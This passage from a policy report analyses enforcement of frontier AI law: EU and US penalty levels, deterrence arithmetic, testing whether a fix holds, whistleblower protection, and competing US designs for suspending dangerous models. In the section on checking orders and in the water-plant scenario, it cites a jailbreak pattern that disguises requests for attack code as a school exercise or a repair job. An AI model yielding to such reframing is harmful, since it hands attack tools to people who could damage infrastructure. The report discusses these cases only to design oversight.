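Accounts of the maximum EU fine differ. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for a provider that refuses information or access. The European Commission's text of *Article 101* sets the same maximum for every offence it lists. The lower figures probably come from Article 99(5), where a chart in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* places them, and which sets fines for giving misleading information to national authorities and to the bodies that certify AI products.

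The lower limit would weaken deterrence, because a company hiding a serious breach could cut its maximum fine by two-thirds by refusing to hand over the evidence. Under the actual text, refusing does not lower the maximum. Refusal is easy to prove, since the Commission knows what it asked for and whether it arrived, but a false answer can be as hard to detect as the breach it conceals.

The Commission has to show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, so it can fine a careless company without proving a deliberate breach.

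Both American states considered higher penalties. Amendments cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. New York's maximums were originally $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of the computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

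### A worked case

Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of €40 billion could gain €200 million by skipping a legally required test and releasing a model a few weeks early. The maximum EU fine is 3% of that turnover, or €1.2 billion.

| Chance of proof | Expected EU fine | Expected fine with a cap of 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | €12 million | 10,000 |
| 10% | €120 million | 100,000 |
| 20% | €240 million | 200,000 |
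| 100% | €1.2 billion | 1 million |

The EU fine fails to deter the company at a 10% chance of proof and succeeds at 20%. The break-even chance is 200/1,200, or about 17%. This is harder to reach than it may sound, because the authority has to succeed at several stages. If it has a 50% chance of noticing the skipped test, a 60% chance of proving it and a 60% chance of being willing to fine the company, the overall chance is 18%, barely enough to deter. If the threat of American tariffs lowered the last of these three chances to 50%, the overall chance would fall to 15% and the company would skip the test.

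SB 53's cap of about one million per violation would not deter a developer even if proof were certain, because an attorney general would have to establish some 200 separate violations to cancel the gain. SB 53 also doesn't explain how to count violations. SB 1047's formula would have come closer to deterring. For a model that cost €1 billion in computing power, the maximum penalty would have been €100 million for a first violation, which is still too little, and €300 million for a later one, which would deter if the chance of proof exceeded two-thirds.

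A suspension can cost a company far more than an American fine. If the developer earns a quarter of its revenue from one model and has to withdraw it for 18 days, as long as the controls on Fable 5 lasted, it loses

€40 billion × 0.25 × 18/365 ≈ €490 million.

That is about €27 million a day, so a suspension of just over a week would cancel the gain from skipping the test. The estimate may be too high, because some customers would switch to the developer's other models and the developer would spend less on computing. It may be too low if customers left for good. Either way, the developer would start losing money on the first day of a suspension, whereas it might not pay a fine for years.

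Becker's essay helps to explain why a fine is a better punishment than a suspension. A fine transfers money from the offender to the public, so society loses almost nothing beyond the cost of collecting it. Most other punishments also hurt people who did nothing wrong, and a suspension hurts the customers who depend on the model. An authority should therefore use fines to punish and suspend a model to remove a danger.

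### What the calculation leaves out

The worked case assumes the maximum fine, which the company may not face. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and any commitments the provider made. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. If the company expected to pay €400 million, the chance of proof would have to exceed 50%.

Article 101 also uses the previous year's turnover, which favours companies that are growing fast. A new developer with billions from investors but only €100 million in revenue would face a maximum of €15 million.

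A company that expects to win a race has much more to gain. Suppose releasing first raises a developer's chance of dominating a market by five percentage points, and dominance would be worth €50 billion to it. Its expected gain grows by €2.5 billion, more than twice the maximum EU fine. The fine wouldn't deter it even if a violation were certain to be proved, but an order that kept the model off the market could remove the advantage.

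Other omissions make penalties look weaker than they are. Banks and hospitals may drop a supplier that has misled a regulator, and investors may pay less for its shares. Managers might also behave differently if they were personally liable, but none of the three provisions in the table fines individuals.

A company can also be fined more than a year after it puts a model on sale. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026, the Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine, or five years from the end of the breach if it continued. Each formal request for information restarts this period, up to a total of ten years, excluding time in court. Decisive evidence could therefore still come from an employee who leaves the company three years after the breach.

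Neither the EU nor California is known to have penalised a frontier developer under these laws, so nobody can yet test the calculation against how such developers behave.

### Checking that an order worked

After an order, an authority knows which company to examine and what should have changed, so it is much more likely to detect a breach. But it still has to check whether the developer solved the problem or only made it harder to detect.

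Testers need to try more than the request that led to the order, because a developer can easily pass a repeat of the original test by blocking that one case. Suppose testers got a model to write attack code by presenting the request as a school exercise. After the fix, they could try 50 rewordings of this trick and 150 other ways of getting the same code. If the model refuses all 50 rewordings but only 60 of the 150 others, the developer has blocked the trick, but the code is still easy to get. Anthropic's published success rate for Fable 5's new filter is for Amazon's technique, so it doesn't show how well the filter stops a different one.

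The testers should keep most of their new requests secret from the developer, which could otherwise train the model on them. They also need to include harmless requests, as China's registration tests do. They should repeat the test on the next version of the model, since a fix can disappear in later training.

Logs can show when a fix reached each product and whether anyone kept using a model that the developer was supposed to withdraw. The developer keeps these logs and may leave something out, so an authority should compare them with the billing records of the cloud providers that sell the model. The EU's implementing regulation also provides for a model provider to share information in real time or near real time, with the Commission deciding how and for how long. The AI Office could use this to track the rate of blocked requests for several weeks after a fix.

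Inspectors can examine what testers can't see from outside. If an order required better monitoring of AI agents, an inspector could pick a recent alert and ask who read it and what they did next. A company that had installed monitoring software but assigned nobody to watch it would have trouble answering. Old documents help too. In California, a developer that redacts a published safety document must keep the redacted information for five years, so the attorney general can try to obtain it later.

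A good order makes these checks easier by naming the model versions it covers, the deadline, the test the developer has to pass and who will run it. Otherwise the two sides may argue about compliance as they did about the original finding. The Commission can reopen proceedings it has closed if a measure proves ineffective, if a provider breaks its binding commitments, or if the decision to close them relied on misleading information. This is a useful safeguard, but somebody has to keep testing after the case is closed, and the AI Office has few people to spare.

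### Whistleblowers

Reports from employees can make a breach easier to prove. In the worked case, a whistleblowing system that raised the chance of proof from 10% to 20% would make a previously ineffective fine deter the breach, without raising the maximum fine.

The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports with supporting documents. Officials can send follow-up questions through a secure inbox without learning who the person is, which is useful because a first report often lacks the detail an investigator needs. Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* noted that legal protection would apply only from August 2026, so people who used the tool earlier risked retaliation from their employers.

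California's SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. This demanding standard helps employees who can't see the company's internal discussions. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and share the reports every quarter with directors and senior officers, except any who are accused.

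But this protection covers only employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who noticed that a fix had never gone live might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but doesn't mention foreign regulators. An engineer in San Francisco who told the AI Office about a false answer to one of its demands would need another law to protect them, or would have to stay anonymous. California could fix this by extending the list to foreign authorities that supervise the same developers.

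A whistleblower's report is usually a lead rather than proof, since the person may have seen only part of what happened or may hold a grudge. An authority can use it to ask for a particular document by name, which is much harder for a company to evade than a general question about its safety practices.

### Compliance on paper

Some companies respond to a rule by changing what they write down. SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, so the easiest way to comply may be to weaken the framework. The developer has to publish and justify any material change within 30 days, which lets outsiders compare the versions. If a company drops a required test shortly after struggling to pass it, an authority should treat that as a warning even though the company is now complying.

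Incident reports can mislead in a similar way. After a large fine, a developer may report fewer incidents because its models have become safer or because its staff have become more reluctant to call something an incident. An authority can tell which by checking what share of the incidents discovered by outsiders the developer had already reported. If that share falls from 18 out of 20 before the fine to 8 out of 20 afterwards, the developer is probably hiding more. From 2027, California's emergency office will publish yearly summaries of the incidents it has reviewed, but these will be anonymous and combined, so only officials who can see the original reports will be able to make this comparison for a particular company.

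## Choosing an arrangement that joins the two powers

Legislators who want findings about a model to lead to orders can borrow from four existing designs. A single regulator can judge the evidence and decide, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does for medicines. A separate investigator can publish findings that a regulator has to answer, as happens after air accidents. Private auditors can do the testing under a government licence. The government can also take its evidence to a judge. By December 2026, American legislators had received proposals resembling each of these designs and had passed none.

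### Four designs already in use

Before a drug company can sell a medicine, it has to show the FDA that the benefits outweigh the risks. The company pays for the trials, so the agency mostly checks the company's evidence. A standard review takes about ten months. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 less than five months after announcing the first Mythos, so a regulator working at the FDA's pace would often approve models that developers had already replaced.

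The US health secretary can suspend an approved drug immediately as an "imminent hazard", but has done so only once, in 1977, with the diabetes drug phenformin. Companies usually withdraw a dangerous drug themselves when the FDA presses them. An emergency power with a high legal threshold may therefore matter mostly as a threat.

In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft and airlines. The NTSB can compel evidence but can't ground an aircraft. Congress separated the NTSB completely from the Transportation Department in 1975, because an investigator may have to criticise the regulator. The transportation secretary must answer each recommendation in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. The public can read both the recommendation and the answer. For years, the NTSB has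 reported that recipients accept about 80% of its recommendations.

That is a high rate for a body that can't give orders, but it probably overstates the board's influence, since it counts easy and hard changes equally. Some hard changes take a very long time. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67 people. *Lawmakers strike bipartisan aviation safety deal after deadly DC midair crash* (Carter, 2026) reports that members of Congress agreed almost two years later to require tracking tools that investigators believed could have prevented the collision. The NTSB had been recommending such equipment long before the crash.

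UK AISI and CAISI already resemble the NTSB, except that they can't compel evidence and nobody has to respond to their findings. Changing those two things would be a much smaller reform than creating a new regulator.

Private auditors check the accounts of listed companies, and since 2002 a public board has inspected the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Congress created the board after the energy company Enron collapsed despite favourable reports from its auditor. A similar arrangement for AI could draw on more testers than a government can hire, but few suitable firms exist. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, therefore wants the government to do the checking at first and gradually hand it over to approved private firms, while keeping the authority to act if they fail.

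In a court, the government and the developer each present experts and a judge decides, as in antitrust cases. A judge is harder to pressure than an official, but may be new to the technical questions. Courts can also act quickly. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day, though it normally lasts only 14 days, with one extension allowed.

The table compares the four designs. Its entries for auditors and courts use the terms of two American proposals, the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July 2026 and a draft bill by Anthropic.

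| | Single regulator (medicines) | Separate investigator (aviation) | Licensed auditors (FRONTIER Act) | Court (Anthropic's draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | The regulator | The investigator | The developer, from licensed firms | The developer, from firms that certify themselves |
| Is access guaranteed | Yes, since there is no approval without data | Yes, by subpoena | Yes, to unredacted material at any time | Through required assessments, then through the court |
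| Are findings public | Mostly, after approval | Yes, with the regulator's answer | A redacted compliance audit | Usually, apart from confidential evidence |
| Trigger | The company hasn't shown that benefits outweigh risks | An accident for the investigator, a safety rule for the regulator | An imminent catastrophic risk | An imminent catastrophic risk |
| Who decides | The regulator | The regulator | The commerce secretary | A federal judge |
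| Speed | Months, or at once in an emergency | An answer within 90 days | Referral within 72 hours, then no deadline | Days for a temporary order, months for a full hearing |
| Appeal | To a court | To a court, against the regulator's order | An expedited hearing, then the courts | To a higher court |

### The American proposals

The FRONTIER Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, has the most detailed auditor scheme of the House bills. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new under secretary in the Commerce Department would license auditors called "independent verification organizations". A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain one. An auditor that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours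 to refer the matter to the commerce secretary.

The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, including the developer's own use of it. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. The secretary would have to state the basis for each order and the conditions for ending it, and justify the order at an expedited hearing. A developer that ignored an order would risk a penalty of $10 million per violation per day, so a single violation could wipe out a $200 million gain in 20 days. These terms supply most of what was missing when Commerce suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. The bill would also make this the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but an official who wanted to avoid the procedure might still cite a different reason, such as foreign espionage.

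The bill's weak point is that only an imminent catastrophic risk would trigger the emergency power. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines a catastrophic risk in much the same way as the state laws, and an imminent one as "present or impending". Auditors would assess more broadly whether a developer has reduced the risk enough for a model's benefits to outweigh it. A model could fail that assessment without posing an imminent catastrophic risk, and the secretary could not use the emergency power against it. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, similarly complains that officials would see a lot but could act only on large events.

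Trahan has since revised the bill. The July version had two main weaknesses. It let the developer choose its auditor, and it provided nothing between advice and an emergency order. Her November summary addresses these with assigned evaluators and corrective orders. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revision also leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

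The main obstacle to the Great American AI Act, an earlier draft by the same two members, had been its ban on state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. The bill's licensed auditors could only have given advice. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the bill the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged that, as written, the ban on state laws made it worse than nothing.

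The SAFE AI Act, sponsored by two Democrats and a Republican, comes closest to creating a single regulator. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) includes civil penalties and emergency authority against models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Hashim and colleagues explain that government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release and before internal use. The government would set safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gained new capabilities.

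The secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, the secretary might have the power to halt a model but no embedded evaluators to judge whether a halt was necessary. Congress could reduce this problem by giving CAISI access to models from the first day and setting the detailed standards later.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before an advanced model is released, as with a medicine, but private verification organisations would do the testing. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Homeland Security Department could order emergency action against a dangerous system after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI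 cyber incident* (2026).

Other proposals would strengthen the tester without giving it power over developers. The AI Security and Innovation Act would establish CAISI in law and authorise $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called the sum "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment for $100 million. Transformer reports that the bill also requires a study of moving CAISI out of NIST. A legal basis would make the centre harder for a president to abolish, but developers could still ignore it.

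OpenAI's plan for federal legislation goes further by making a CAISI evaluation compulsory before release. But CAISI could not block the model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that the requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to finish evaluations on time. It also suggests that with roughly five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new private industry of assessors.

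Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wants NIST to set standards and both government and private testers to examine models continuously. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), a committee aide suggests that national security experts handle biological and nuclear weapons, and that private testers handle models that deceive their operators. This division is sensible, but Cantwell has not decided how to enforce the standards.

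Anthropic's draft, which leaked in October, would let judges decide whether to block a model. According to Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, the trigger would be an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Commerce would have to make a detailed case separate from any evaluator's report, and the judge would decide every question "without deference" to either. The judge would also have to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode objected that the draft doesn't mention the harm of leaving the model available. Commerce would surely argue that point anyway, but the omission could affect the outcome of a close case.

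After the June suspension, Anthropic understandably would rather face a judge than a cabinet secretary. Letting evaluators certify themselves is harder to defend. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, whom Hashim quotes, expects auditors to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits". Anthropic has promised to revise the draft's wording on state laws. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for considerably more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including evaluators inside laboratories and government power to block risky training. He also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

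A clearinghouse could stop auditors from competing to please developers. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo, proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, assign them to developers and collect fees from companies that opt in. The memo covers how evaluators are chosen and paid, so Congress would have to combine it with a law for ordering developers to change their models. Voluntary fees also seem to be a weakness, because the developers most in need of an independent auditor have the least reason to opt in.

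| Proposal | Who would test | Who could stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Licensed auditors | Commerce secretary | Introduced 23 July, referred to two House committees |
| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revision | Assigned evaluators | The government, which could also issue corrective orders | Summary published 19 November |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators | Commerce secretary | Discussion draft published 2 December |
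| MONITOR Act | Private verification organisations | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Newly introduced in the Senate |
| Great American AI Act | Licensed auditors | Not the auditors, whose advice is optional | Discussion draft, never introduced |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | CAISI | Nobody | Approved by a House committee in June |
| Cantwell's framework | Government and private testers | Undecided | Principles without bill text |
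| Anthropic's draft | Self-certified evaluators | A federal judge | Leaked 16 October, under revision |
| Amodei's plan | Outside testers and evaluators inside laboratories | The government | An outline |
| Clearinghouse | Accredited auditors | Outside its scope | A policy memo from September |

Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, and Targeted News Service give the dates for the two House bills. The new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). None of the bills is likely to pass before then, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control both houses, but most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports that in September Trump was dismissing the urgency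 of federal regulation.

Private auditing may begin even if none of these bills passes. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Unless Congress adds a licensing system, developers will choose those auditors themselves.

### One dangerous flaw in four systems

Suppose that on day 0 an evaluator finds that a chatbot with 40 million users will write working attacks on water plants' control systems if the user describes the job as a repair. No other widely available model will do this. The developer accepts that the flaw exists but considers it minor. It wants 60 days to retrain the model and won't take it offline in the meantime.

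The dates below are estimates, apart from the 90-day and 72-hour limits.

| Design | Who is told | Who decides | First possible order | Where it can stall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single regulator | The regulator's enforcement staff, on day 0 | The head of the regulator | Day 3, after a second team repeats the test | Officials who approved the model don't want to admit a mistake |
| Separate investigator | The regulator, on day 2 | The regulator | Day 3, but its answer isn't due until day 92 | The regulator waits or refuses |
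| Licensed auditors | The commerce secretary, by day 5 | The commerce secretary | Day 6 | The auditor doesn't call the risk imminent, or the secretary does nothing |
| Court | The Commerce Department, by day 5 | A judge | Day 12, after a week of preparation | Commerce can't build a case, or the judge believes the developer's experts |

The investigator relies mainly on publicity for influence, but publishing the details of a flaw would show attackers how to exploit it, a problem that rarely arises in aviation. It could instead announce that it had found a serious flaw and asked for a suspension, without describing the method. That would put some pressure on the regulator, though outsiders couldn't judge whether the investigator or the regulator was right.

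Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order issued on day 6 would expire on day 51, nine days before the developer finished retraining. The secretary would need a final order to cover the gap, and would have to lift it once the developer had met the conditions. The auditor's 72-hour deadline also starts only when the auditor has decided that the risk is imminent, so an auditor could take three weeks to decide without missing it. If a cloud company found the flaw, as Amazon did with Fable 5, the auditor would have no duty to refer it until the auditor had heard about it and agreed that the risk was imminent.

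A temporary court order issued on day 12 could last until day 40 with its one extension. Commerce would have to win a longer injunction before then, so it would need expert witnesses ready within a month. A department with its own testers could do this, but if it relied on the developer's evaluators, its best witness might work for a company the developer paid.

### Keeping the powers apart or joining them

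People are more open with an investigator who can't punish them. American law encourages such openness in aviation by keeping the NTSB's reports out of lawsuits for damages. For AI, this is a better argument for protecting what engineers say than for shielding the model from restrictions. A law could forbid the regulator to fine a company based on its engineers' statements, but still let the regulator restrict a dangerous model based on test results.

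Separation also protects scientific judgment. In 2004 the drug company Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx because it raised the risk of heart attacks. David Graham, a safety scientist at the FDA, told the Senate that managers had pressed him to soften his conclusions, and that the office that approved a drug was often the greatest obstacle to acting on its dangers. A body that licensed frontier models would be similarly tempted to defend its earlier decisions.

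A third reason is political, since a minister who wants to punish a company can do so more easily with control of both the testing laboratory and the order. Yet separating the two protected Anthropic very little in June 2026, because the American official who signed the order didn't need the tester's opinion. Separation prevents abuse only if the law requires a written technical finding before an order, or very soon after it.

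Joining the two powers in one agency allows faster action, because handing a report from a tester to a regulator takes time. The people who receive the report may also not understand it. Clearer accountability is at least as important a reason to join the powers. After a disaster, a separate tester can say that it gave a warning and the regulator can say that the warning was unclear, but a single agency can't shift the blame this way.

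But an agency with both powers can still fail to act. The FAA can both certify aircraft and ground them. In December 2018, weeks after the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, its analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. A second crash in March 2019 killed 157 people. No rule had required the agency to explain publicly why it was waiting.

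On balance, the evidence favours separate bodies with a strict duty to respond. The 90 days allowed in aviation would be far too long for a flaw in a deployed model, but the same design could work with a shorter deadline. Joining the powers makes more sense for a country that can't staff two competent bodies, provided different people inside the agency approve models and investigate them afterwards.

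### Capture, false alarms and large firms

All four designs are vulnerable to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises, though a judge is probably the least vulnerable. To deter lenient audits, the FRONTIER Act would revoke an auditor's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer ignored. This would give auditors a strong reason to report problems, but also a reason to protect themselves by reporting every conceivable weakness, which could bury the serious ones. Assigning auditors to developers seems a better remedy, because it removes the reason for leniency without rewarding excessive warnings.

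False alarms can be common even with a good test. Suppose that 2% of models have a dangerous flaw, and that the test detects 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Among 1,000 models, the test flags 18 of the 20 dangerous ones and 49 of the 980 safe ones, so only 18 of the 67 alarms, or 27%, are genuine.

If a second team repeats the test on the 67 flagged models, and its errors are independent of the first team's, it will flag about 16 of the dangerous models again and two or three of the safe ones. About 87% of the models flagged twice are therefore dangerous, but the second team also wrongly clears about two dangerous models. After only one positive test, the chance of a catastrophic flaw is 27%, which can easily justify a pause of several days but hardly a permanent withdrawal. An authority should therefore be able to suspend a model briefly on the result of one good test, but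 need confirmation to extend the suspension.

The real error rates for frontier models are unknown, and the two teams could make the same mistake. If the dispute is about severity, as with the bypass in Fable 5, the second team should compare the model with other models instead of repeating the test.

The third objection is that rules entrench large firms, which can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than their smaller rivals. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by requiring auditors only for the very largest developers. But a start-up with $20 billion from investors and almost no revenue could then train one of the world's most capable models without an auditor. The under secretary could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, so the law would also miss dangerous models that developers later learned to train with less computation. Under a better rule, a test result could bring a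 developer of any size under the law, and the government would pay for the first evaluation.

### What *Loper Bright* and *Slaughter* change

Two recent Supreme Court decisions affect how much Congress can entrust to an expert agency. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the court ended the 40-year-old practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, so judges now decide for themselves what the law means. They still give considerable weight to an agency's findings of fact, and Congress can still expressly leave certain details to an agency.

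For the flaw in the chatbot, a court would therefore normally respect a careful finding that the model can attack water plants. But the judge would decide, without deferring to the commerce secretary, whether that makes a catastrophe "impending" when no attacker has yet tried, because that is a question about what the law means. A bill can reduce this uncertainty by describing the trigger in terms a laboratory can test, or by expressly authorising the agency to define it. Anthropic's draft goes well beyond *Loper Bright*, because under it the judge would owe no deference on the facts either.

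*Trump v. Slaughter*, from the court's 2025–26 term, arose when the president dismissed a member of the Federal Trade Commission without the cause the law required. The Federation of American Scientists says both decisions place new limits on the independence and expertise of federal agencies, and expects the agencies' neutral technical oversight to erode. Congress can no longer rely on fixed terms of office to keep an AI regulator out of politics. Investigators can be dismissed too, as the NTSB's vice-chairman was by Trump in May 2025.

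The Federation concludes that private auditors should do more of the work under federal oversight. That would make it harder for a president to control every test, but officials would still accredit the auditors, so some political influence would remain. Congress can also protect the findings by setting a publication date in law and allowing only specific redactions. No statute required CAISI to publish its reports, so officials could stop them with an instruction. Under the proposed law, a president could still replace the centre's head, but the new head would have to publish or openly break the law.

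### Terms for a workable law

A good American law could combine the SAFE AI Act's evaluators with the FRONTIER Act's power to issue orders. Government testers would have standing access to the few frontier developers, and assigned private auditors would do routine checks. When the testers reported a serious flaw, the commerce secretary would have three days to suspend the model, order a smaller correction or refuse in writing. A suspension would lapse after two weeks unless a second team confirmed the finding, and the developer could go to court from the first day. Congress would receive the secretary's reasons at once, and the public would see them once the flaw was fixed.

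This would still depend on a secretary willing to act, but a refusal would be recorded as a named official's decision. Other governments could adopt the same duty without copying the rest. The EU could require the AI Office to answer every alert from the scientific panel within a fixed number of days. Britain could require ministers to tell Parliament what they have done about each serious weakness that UK AISI has reported and the developer has not fixed. Neither change would give the evaluators power over a developer.
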